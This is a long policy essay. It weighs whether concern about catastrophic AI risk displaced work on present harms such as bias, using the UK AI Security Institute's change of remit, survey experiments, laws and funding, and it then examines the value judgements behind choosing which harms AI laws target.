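On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

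Ministers separated security harms from rights harms. They kept those that police and intelligence agencies deal with, including fraud and abuse images, and dropped those that belong to equality law and free expression. Fraud and abuse images are present harms, so ministers are unlikely to have been clearing away present harms to make room for future ones.

Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, though he cited no evidence for this, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. Other parts of the department were already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge grant scheme and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and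 reliable. Kyle also mentioned the danger of models acting harmfully without human direction, so he had not dropped the more speculative risks.

Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. There is some support for this, since three of the four original areas concerned misuse, safeguards or loss of control. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government had already written that other international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias and discrimination. But discrimination was on the institute's original list, so removing it was a change unless the institute had been doing almost nothing about it. Some research on society survived, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's home page still featured a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

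### The objections

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that ministers had promised to tackle a range of harms through the agency and now had no clear plan for them. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried that if the government ignored the choice of training data, the largest internet platforms would make that choice for everyone.

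The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was concerned instead about the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), feared that superficial checks would lead to models being approved for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies. Khlaaf's statement doesn't mention bias. Khlaaf was criticising how the British institute might do its security work, and the criticism would apply even if the institute had kept its whole remit.

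Birtwistle was right that ministers had withdrawn a commitment. The scandals support his case less well, because the institute's founders told it to focus on the most advanced AI, and the Dutch benefits model was far too small and simple to fall within that focus. Britain mainly lost research on bias in frontier models, along with tools that might have helped other bodies, such as methods for finding bias in training data.

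Keeping a harm within the institute's remit has not guaranteed protection from it. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's testing before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The institute can warn a company about a model but cannot block the model.

### Who handles bias in Britain

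In November 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, referred to the Fairness Innovation Challenge in the past tense, which suggests it had ended (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that existing regulators were responsible for finding and addressing bias in their own sectors. Computer Weekly (2026) counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of which deals only with AI.

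This arrangement has one advantage for people harmed by small models. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a company's legal responsibilities are the same whether it uses AI or linear regression, a simple statistical method (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). So nobody has to argue about whether a basic screening tool counts as AI, which might be disputed under the EU's AI Act.

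The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law and can demand the data behind a system that seems to produce discriminatory results. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the commission lacked capacity more than legal powers (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). She described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because face-recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's support.

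Stephenson also raised a smaller case that resembles the Dutch scandal. The British tax authority used automated data matching to look for parents who had left the country but were still claiming child benefit. She said that in 63% of the cases, the parents had not permanently left. Some had come home through Ireland, so the travel data did not show their return.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has published guidance on bias and is gaining the power to make companies pay for independent technical reports. Ofcom, the communications regulator, employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but it can act on discriminatory content only if the content is criminal or harmful to children. Neither the equality commission nor the Information Commissioner's Office can block an AI product's release. When ministers removed bias from the remit of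 the one body with routine early access to frontier models, they left it to regulators that mostly act once people are using a system.

### Experiments on public concern

Warnings of extinction might also weaken action on present harms by changing what voters worry about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

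Each experiment worked roughly as follows:

1. The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups.
2. Three of the groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. The control group read nothing.
3. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

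The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. It is adjusted because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if all the effects were zero.

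| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
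| Immediate harm is likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, and in the February experiment they also increased worry about immediate harm. All groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, though they judged the possible impacts to be about equal. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that no consistent evidence shows the headlines distracted people from immediate harms.

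The May result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result. A calculation from the published p-value shows that the June data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

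The design also let participants rate every risk as serious. Someone could rate extinction as an 8 and bias as a 9, but a minister has to choose which problem a team works on. Participants also answered after reading five headlines, which can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. The researchers asked some participants to rank risks or support a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the paper's argument rests on the ratings.

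*From catastrophic to concrete* adds a reason to doubt that voters are pushing politicians to focus on catastrophe. The Centre for Future Generations and its partners tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A politician seeking votes would therefore have more reason to talk about children's safety than extinction.

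The experiments measured public concern, whereas most versions of the displacement claim are about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once accepted the distraction argument, now thinks it was wrong about policy as well, because campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

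### Laws

Comparing what different places have enacted is more useful than counting enacted laws by type of harm. A count would give only a rough answer, because a statute covering every employer in a state would count the same as one covering a single kind of fake image.

| Place | Law on catastrophic risk from large models | Examples of rules on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Discrimination rules for automated hiring; marks on AI-generated media; privacy rules on automated decisions from 2027 |
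| New York | From January 2027 | New York City's bias audits of hiring tools |
| Illinois | From January 2027 | Ban on AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment |
| European Union | In force since August 2025 | Ban on nudifier apps; rules on hiring and credit from December 2027 |
| Colorado | None | Notices and explanations from 2027, after the repeal of a stronger act |
| Tennessee | None | Liability for tools made to copy voices without permission |
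| Britain | None by May 2026 | General equality and data law; powers over illegal content from chatbots |

Places with frontier laws have passed at least as many laws on present harms as places without them, and possibly more. Colorado weakened its discrimination law, but it had no frontier law that could have caused the change.

The presence of both frontier laws and discrimination laws in the same states is weak evidence against displacement. California regulates many things that other states leave alone, so it would probably have more laws of both kinds even if each frontier law displaced a law on discrimination. New York City passed its audit law in 2021 and Illinois its employment law in 2024, before either state had a frontier law, so neither is evidence of what legislators did after they turned to catastrophic risk.

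California's record after September 2025 is more informative but mixed. Two weeks after signing the frontier law, Governor Newsom signed one requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who mention suicide. On the same day he vetoed a bill that would have made employers tell workers about automated decisions and limited their use in dismissals. Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and would burden businesses using harmless tools. His objection, which resembles businesses' complaint about Colorado's act, was unrelated to catastrophe.

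The EU's unequal timetable fits the displacement claim better, but the practical difficulty of supervising so many companies is enough to explain it.

In Britain, attention to frontier models affected planned legislation more than enacted law. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers had delayed their promised AI bill and described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Meanwhile, Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gives ministers powers over illegal content from chatbots, another present harm that got attention when it was also a crime.

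The international agenda has also moved toward present harms. At Bletchley in 2023, three of the four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth concerned effects on society. After the 2026 summit in India, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that governments were now talking much more about harms people experience today, such as dangers to children and violence against women. That is one minister's impression, but if it is right, an early emphasis on catastrophe did not keep present harms off the agenda for long.

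### Money and staff

Public spending is more lopsided than legislation. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out four security measures:

| Measure | New money |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
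| **Total** | **£415 million** |

None of these covers discrimination. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, so present and near-term harms did receive some funding.

The equality commission's budget has been £17.1 million a year since 2012, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI. The institute's extra money alone is seven times that annual budget, although the government may spread it over several years. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the freeze amounted to a 35% cut over the past decade, and that the commission expected only a small rise in the coming year. If the 35% reflects inflation, restoring the budget's old value would cost about £9 million a year.

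But the freeze began 11 years before the institute existed, so the institute can't have caused it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had also lost staff over several decades before anyone proposed a compute threshold. In both countries, the agencies responsible for present harms were weak before catastrophic AI risk became a political issue.

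Attention to catastrophe could still help explain why Britain's freeze has lasted. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before the 2025 spending review, and Stephenson said they never did so with the equality commission. The institute's work grew during the same period. But a government that could find £415 million could also have found £9 million. The commission seems to have lost out because ministers did not want to spend more on it, rather than because AI security had used up the money.

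Private funding for work on AI's present harms shows no sign of having collapsed soon after public discussion of AI and extinction rose sharply in spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. This was roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI that included rights and present harms. These examples don't cover the whole field, and the sums might have been larger without the talk of extinction.

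Comparable staffing figures for different harms are scarce. Ofcom's 60 specialists work across several sectors, from broadcasting to online safety, and the equality commission's evidence gives no equivalent number. In the United States, New York is creating a specialised office and an enforcement unit for its frontier law, while Colorado's legislature assumed that its new rules on automated decisions would need less than half a full-time post in their first year. The gap is large, but the two states made these decisions separately, so New York's staffing did not reduce Colorado's.

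### Which form of the claim the evidence supports

The evidence supports a narrow form of the displacement claim. Officials in one British institution gave up work on discrimination while expanding work on security, which covered present crimes as well as possible catastrophes. There is little support for the broader claim that concern about catastrophe generally reduces concern about present harms, or the laws and spending that address them. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against a large effect on the public, and the comparison of laws does not show an effect on legislators. Funding does differ, but the causes either predate the concern about catastrophe or are unknown.

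Ministers may have found bias and freedom of speech politically awkward, or thought that an institute closer to the intelligence agencies should avoid them. Either motive explains the British decision at least as well as displacement does, because Kyle's department dropped both subjects in the same sentence, and concern about biological weapons gives no particular reason to drop freedom of speech. Trump's revocation of Biden's order is even harder to explain by displacement, because it ended the reporting rules for large models and the civil-rights instructions at the same time.

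One version of the displacement argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper adds that even if the talk did increase investment, proponents would still have to show that investment reduces work on present harms. A graph in which concern about extinction rises while civil-rights enforcement falls would not show that the talk increases investment or that investment reduces this work.

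A better test would follow the working time of particular staff before and after their organisation takes on frontier AI, and compare it with a similar organisation that doesn't:

displacement effect ≈ (change in the first organisation) − (change in the second)

The New York attorney general's office would be a good one to study, because it will enforce the frontier law from January 2027 and also handles discrimination cases. If its civil-rights staff spent 50,000 hours on investigations in 2026 and 44,000 in 2027, while staff in a similar state without a frontier law went from 50,000 to 48,000, the estimated effect would be a loss of 4,000 hours (New York's drop of 6,000 minus the other state's drop of 2,000). Researchers would need several years of earlier data to check that the two offices had been following similar trends. They would also need to know whether the new frontier unit hired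 outside experts with new money or borrowed the office's existing investigators, which would take more from civil-rights work.

Survey researchers could test this more directly by asking legislators or senior officials to divide a fixed budget among biological weapons, fraud and discrimination, rather than asking the public to rate each risk separately. Half the participants would first read about catastrophic risk. If that half gave less to fraud or discrimination than the other half did, displacement would look much more plausible, and the result would also show which of the two present harms was more vulnerable.

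## Whether choosing the target harm is a value judgement

An official dividing a fixed budget between efforts to prevent biological attacks, fraud and discrimination would need a way to compare deaths, stolen savings and lost jobs. Legislators face the same problem when they write a harm definition. They can use evidence to estimate how often each harm happens and how well a law might prevent it, but they also have to decide how much each harm matters.

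### How values enter a measure of risk

Fischhoff argues in *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, that deciding what to measure involves value judgements, even before anyone decides what to do about a risk. Even a simple count of deaths involves such judgements. It gives the death of a child the same weight as the death of a 90-year-old, whereas a count of lost years of life gives the child's death more weight. An average yearly toll treats a technology that kills ten people every year the same as one that kills nobody for a century and then kills a thousand.

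Analysts also have to decide which cases to group together. Fischhoff notes that lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about when lead solder in tuna cans does not. In a similar example from the National Academies, regulators can assess dioxins alone or the thousands of chlorine compounds that include them. The wider category makes chlorine itself the hazard, with large consequences for the chemical industry. California's single-incident condition is also a decision about grouping, because it prevents 500,000 small frauds from counting as one large loss.

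Fischhoff adds that a definition based on one kind of loss favours technologies that do harm in many ways. California's definition has some of this effect because it counts casualties and property damage separately, so an attack that falls slightly short of both thresholds doesn't qualify. According to *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, whoever controls how risk is defined also controls which solution counts as rational.

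Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, extends the argument to the decision to treat AI's harms as risks at all. Regulators who take this approach usually assume that people will use a technology and try to make it safer, which makes a ban less likely. They assess effects across whole populations, so a modest benefit to many people can obscure a severe harm to a few. Risk regulation also tends to focus on harms that analysts can count, and it often provides no compensation.

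Kaminski's criticism also applies to use-based rules, because she was writing mainly about impact assessments and the draft AI Act, before any of the American frontier laws. A rule on hiring software, for example, has to define fairness. Some American lawyers think discrimination law should require employers to treat everyone the same, while others think identical treatment can keep a group disadvantaged.

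Her point about countable harms only partly fits the catastrophe laws. Deaths are easy to count afterwards, but the probability of a biological attack is very hard to estimate. An employer, by contrast, can count rejected applicants by group fairly easily. Measurability helps explain why legislators chose compute for the size trigger, but not why they chose catastrophe as the harm to target.

### Two policies compared

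Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A cuts by 1 in 10,000 the chance of an event that would kill 100,000 people. Policy B spares 50,000 people from wrongful rejection by hiring software. On average, Policy A averts

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 deaths.

That average hides a lot, because the policy will almost certainly save nobody and has a very small chance of saving 100,000 people.

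To compare the policies in money, the government needs a dollar value for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, which makes Policy A worth $142 million. If each wrongful rejection costs $10,000 in lost wages, Policy B is worth $500 million. Policy B is worth more than Policy A as long as the average loss is above $2,840.

The ranking changes with the value judgements in this table.

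| Value judgement | Policy A | Policy B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses add up at the values above | $142 million | $500 million | B |
| No number of lost wages can outweigh a death | 10 deaths | No deaths | A |
| A death in a mass disaster counts ten times | $1.42 billion | $500 million | A |
| The same, but losses to poor applicants count three times and all the applicants are poor | $1.42 billion | $1.5 billion | B |
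| Only lasting losses count, and applicants later recover 80% of their wages | $142 million | $100 million | A |
| The state must stop unlawful discrimination whatever else it could do with the money | Not compared | Not compared | B, if the rejections are discriminatory |

Whether refusing to add up small losses favours Policy A depends on when the government compares people's claims. If the disaster would strike at random in a country of 100 million, Policy A cuts each resident's chance of dying by 1 in 10 million. Before the disaster, that gives each resident a weaker claim than an applicant who is sure to lose $10,000. After the disaster, the people killed would have lost far more than any applicant.

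The argument for treating rights as limits is strongest when the state itself violates them, as the Dutch tax authority did. It is weaker when private employers run the software, and it doesn't cover rejections caused by random error. People also have a right to life, so a government that takes rights seriously can't ignore Policy A without explaining why preventing a violation that is sure to happen takes priority over reducing a small chance of many deaths.

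The principle of helping the worst-off first is also ambiguous. Someone who dies in a disaster ends up worse off than someone who loses a job, but the rejected applicants may be poorer than most residents before either policy starts. The triple weight in the table reflects the applicants' position before the policies start.

Giving more weight to irreversible harm favours Policy A, because deaths are permanent while employers can repay lost wages. If only lasting losses count, Policy A ranks first once applicants recover more than about 72% of their wages. But the Dutch parents waited years for compensation, and the applicants suing Workday have received nothing so far. Compensation also moves the loss from the applicant to the employer without removing it, so a government that cares only about total losses would still value Policy B at $500 million.

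This comparison depends just as much on facts. If Policy A cut the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000, it would be worth $1.42 billion without any extra weight for mass deaths. A tenfold disagreement about the chance of disaster therefore matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about how bad the disaster would be. Two legislators who rank the policies differently may not realise whether they disagree about the likelihood or the severity.

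### The price of a death in California's law

California's definition of catastrophe implies a comparison between lives and money. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property losses. If the two are equally serious, and all 50 people die, the implied price of a death is

$1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million.

This is about 40% higher than the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

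At that value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million, and $1 billion to about 70 deaths. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 casualties, which implies a value of only $10 million per person when set against the same $1 billion. By halving the number of people, the legislature raised the implied value per person from well below the official figure to $20 million, well above it.

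The calculation is rough because the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) calls for separate values for injuries. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 50 injuries are as bad as 5 deaths, and equating them with $1 billion implies $200 million per death. Legislators probably didn't intend either exchange rate. They may have picked two numbers that sounded large, and the statute doesn't let anyone trade one off against the other.

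Even the official values are disputed. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value the lives of under-18s at twice those of adults, then withdrew that rule in February 2026. The withdrawn guidance valued a child's life at up to about $26 million. At that value, the deaths of 50 children would equal $1.3 billion, more than California's figure for property damage. Economists can study what parents pay for safer car seats, but whether the state should value a child's life at twice an adult's is partly a moral question.

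### Whether everyone agrees about catastrophe

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that their target is less controversial than this comparison suggests. People disagree about fairness and about how to add up small losses, but almost everyone thinks extinction or the death of millions would be terrible.

For extinction, this reply is very strong if losses can be summed across people. Even without counting future generations, a policy that cut the chance of all 8 billion people dying by about 1 in 230 million would match the $500 million value of Policy B. Tripling the weight of losses to poor applicants would hardly matter. But nobody can estimate a change in probability that small, and a badly designed rule might increase the chance of extinction by as much.

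Agreeing that an outcome is terrible doesn't settle how much to spend on avoiding it. Most people want to prevent catastrophes, but most also condemn racial discrimination, which American and European law prohibit. Legislators with enough money or staff for only one of these widely shared aims would still have to choose between them.

The reply is much weaker at the lower end of the statutory definitions, where an attack that seriously injures 51 people qualifies. Someone could reasonably want a special law for such attacks, perhaps because the next one might be far worse. But the badness of extinction can't by itself explain why they qualify and a million wrongful rejections do not.

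### Whether existing law is enough

A second defence is that legislators needn't rank the harms, because older law already deals with discrimination and fraud, and new law should cover the harms that older law doesn't.

Existing law applied to the Dutch benefits model, to Workday's customers and to the theft from the British energy company, but gave the victims little help when they needed it.

Existing law also covers catastrophes. Murder, computer crime and the possession of biological weapons are already illegal, and victims can sue a negligent company. If existing law made AI-specific rules unnecessary, California wouldn't have needed SB 53.

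Defenders of catastrophe-focused thresholds can answer that punishment and compensation work especially badly after a catastrophe. At the official value of $14.2 million per death, 100,000 deaths come to $1.42 trillion, far more than almost any company could pay, and a terrorist may not care about prison. This is a good reason to require precautions, but it applies to any harm for which later remedies fail. Rejected applicants often can't tell that software treated them unfairly, and fraud victims often can't find the thief, so there is a similar case for requiring precautions from employers, banks and the makers of voice-cloning tools.

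### Whether the choice of metric is technical

Perhaps politicians make a value judgement when they choose the target harm, and experts can do the rest. Much of the work on thresholds fits this description. For example, two people who both want to catch every model that could help with a biological weapon may disagree about whether 10^25 FLOP is low enough, and tests of smaller models could settle their dispute.

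Coal mining shows why not every metric is like this. Fischhoff takes from the researchers Crouch and Wilson the finding that American mines had become much safer over 30 years per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous per employee. An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to see:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Coal dug | 10 million tons | 10 million tons |
| Miners | 10,000 | 4,000 |
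| Deaths in a year | 10 | 5 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Both measures are accurate and concern the same target harm. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might prefer the per-ton measure, while a union leader would care more about the danger to each miner.

The same thing can happen with hiring software. If a vendor halves the tool's error rate while employers triple the number of applicants they screen, the tool is more accurate but wrongly rejects 50% more people. A buyer would probably look at the error rate, and an equality regulator might look at the total. The choice between these measures depends on whose losses the regulator is supposed to limit. Legislators may not have decided that when they named discrimination as the target.

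A similar choice can depend on a single word. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) discuss the disputed word "specific" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones.

As they point out, this reading can exclude a risk that is high in absolute terms just because older models pose it too. Tests can measure how much more dangerous the newest models are, but not whether that increase matters more than the total danger. Lawyers have to look for a rule on that in the law's text, and legislators can change it.

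### What "speculative" means

Critics often call catastrophic AI risks speculative. The word can mean that an event has never happened, that it is unlikely, or that nobody knows how likely it is.

AI has already been used in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and they were far from a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than known ones.

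These are demonstrations of ability. An attacker would still have to make and release a chemical, and the experiment doesn't measure how often people will try. By 2026 it makes little sense to treat every dangerous ability as hypothetical, but the probability of a disaster remains very uncertain.

A poorly known probability isn't necessarily low. The chance of winning a lottery may be known to be 1 in 10 million, while estimates of the danger from AI can differ by a factor of 100 or more. Suppose half of a group of experts think Policy A cuts the chance of disaster by 1 in 100,000, and half think it cuts the chance by 1 in 1,000. On the first estimate the policy averts 1 expected death, and on the second it averts 100. The average is 50.5, worth about $717 million, which puts Policy A ahead of Policy B. The uncertainty has raised the policy's estimated value because the higher estimate accounts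 for most of the average.

A cautious government might accept that average, while another might reasonably refuse to spend money because of a number that comes mostly from its more worried advisers. Kaminski describes a similar divide between the precautionary principle, under which regulators act against serious harms before the science is settled, and approaches that concentrate on known and measurable harms. The second approach can lead regulators to ignore harms they can't measure. She cites a complaint that the US nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify them.

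Hooker calls compute thresholds an example of precautionary policy and compares two historical disasters. In the 1300s, people didn't know that rats helped to carry the plague. In 1666, London's authorities knew about the danger of fire but were slow to act. The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like the plague, since researchers disagree about its sources, while biased hiring is more like the fire. But the plague was deadly even though nobody understood it, so a lack of understanding is a poor reason to ignore a danger.

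Present harms can be speculative in this sense too. Nobody knows how much fraud AI adds or how many qualified people real hiring tools reject. The 50,000 people spared by Policy B and the 1 in 10,000 reduction under Policy A are both invented figures, and a real rule on hiring software might help far fewer people. Discrimination and fraud certainly happen, as critics say, but the benefit of a particular law against them can still be very uncertain.

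The size of a risk also depends on how many decisions a regulator considers together. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the precautionary principle may permit each new AI system but count against the whole series. Suppose a regulator intervenes when the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 in 1,000, and each of 200 models adds a chance of 1 in 20,000. Each model is well below the limit, but together they create a chance of about 1 in 100.

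California's law could miss even the harms it targets, because each large developer plans for the risks from its own models, and all of them could reasonably judge their share too small to be "material". Calculations can show legislators how much it matters whether they assess one model, one company or the whole industry, but can't determine which they should choose.

### How present harms might build into a catastrophe

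Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that enough present harms could cause a catastrophe, whereas the comparison so far has treated the two as competing concerns. She contrasts a decisive risk, such as a superintelligent system suddenly taking control, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't survive a shock.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040:

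1. Fake media and personalised propaganda make it hard for people to agree on basic facts.
2. Poorly protected household devices give criminals a way into larger networks.
3. Surveillance and discriminatory profiling reduce trust in governments, while automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
4. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and distrustful governments can't coordinate a response.
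5. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may not recover.

Suppose that, in a simple model, society starts with 100 units of resilience, AI-related harms remove 3 units a year, and repairs restore 1. After 30 years, 40 units remain. A shock that requires 50 units to survive would then cause a collapse, although society could have survived it at the start. If better regulation cut the yearly damage to 1 unit, resilience would stay at 100.

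The scenario's units are imaginary, and nobody has measured the real rates of damage and repair. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to test the idea with simulations and historical data. The scenario shows how a collapse might happen, but it isn't evidence that one is likely.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most institutions survived it, so it doesn't show that a modern collapse would be permanent.

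The argument would matter for thresholds even if the worst outcome were much milder than extinction. Small models can spread propaganda or help with fraud, so a size trigger would miss many sources of accumulated damage, as would California's single-incident condition. Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced systems and a network of regulators that monitor different sectors and share their findings. Vredenburgh compares this problem to banking before 2008. Banks gradually held less cash in reserve, but they could borrow from each other when they ran short, so the system looked healthy until it was close to failing. Waiting for a warning accident may not work if small failures stay hidden like this.

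Existing catastrophe laws would still help in her scenario, because its final trigger is a huge cyberattack. A law that stopped the attack would prevent that collapse, but society would remain weak and another shock might follow.

If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about catastrophe has a reason to regulate some present harms, though not all of them. The Dutch scandal brought down a government and ruined families, but the state kept working. Biased hiring could matter more if many employers and lenders relied on one model, because the same bias would then spread across many institutions at once, as Hacker and colleagues note. Even so, an unfairly rejected applicant deserves protection whether or not the rejection brings society closer to collapse.

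### What the distraction argument assumes

Critics who think legislators have chosen the wrong target often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, reconstructs this argument in a form that is easier to test. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
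- it lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for self-regulation;
- it helps companies to direct attention towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down, so their influence over AI doesn't need a special explanation. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. Google, for example, suspended a feature of its Gemini model after it produced biased and historically inaccurate images of people.

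The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accepts that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might reduce present harms but do little against some existential risks. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check most of the reasoning. The paper cites Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as evidence that politicians were not fixated on future systems, but that evidence is weaker now because he signed SB 53 a year later.

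The conclusion broadly agrees with the evidence from public-opinion experiments and from the British institute's change of remit. It doesn't settle the value question, because calling something a distraction assumes that something else matters more. If a government moved $10 million from discrimination cases to research on biological weapons, someone who considered weapons the greater danger might call that a sensible correction. Proof that money had moved wouldn't show that the government was wrong, and the lack of such proof doesn't show that legislators chose the right harm.

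### Who should choose

Experts can make value judgements that go largely unnoticed. Kaminski borrows the term "science charade" from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner for policy decisions that experts present as technical ones. Her examples include how American regulators used animal studies to set limits on carcinogens in food. They applied a factor of 100 to allow for differences between animals and people. This factor partly reflected how cautious the regulators wanted to be, but it looked scientific, and few outsiders could challenge it.

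California's elected legislators chose the harms themselves, so voters can at least see who is responsible. In the EU, the experts who wrote the Code narrowed the list of risks that developers must always assess. Hacker and colleagues call the narrowed list a compromise. They also report another scholar's concern about how much political discretion the EU's rules on systemic risk delegate, and to whom.

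Under the Code, companies have part of that discretion, so a business that wants to sell the model makes the first judgement about how much danger the public should bear.

The rules on discrimination have the same problem. Engineers can measure the gap between two groups' rejection rates, but they can't determine from that how large a gap the law should tolerate. Kaminski objected that the draft AI Act left large and contested policy decisions to the private bodies that write technical standards. Wagner found that American agencies often delayed when a law told them to base their rules on science, and Kaminski attributes such delays partly to experts looking for technical answers to moral questions. This may be one reason the EU's standards for high-risk systems were late, but nobody has shown that it was, and standards often take years anyway.

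There are good arguments for giving experts a large role. Compute thresholds go out of date faster than most legislatures can amend them. Elected majorities may also neglect the minorities whom biased software is most likely to reject, and Colorado's legislators repealed the duty of care that would have protected them. But voters can remove legislators who choose the target harm badly, and they can't remove a drafting committee.

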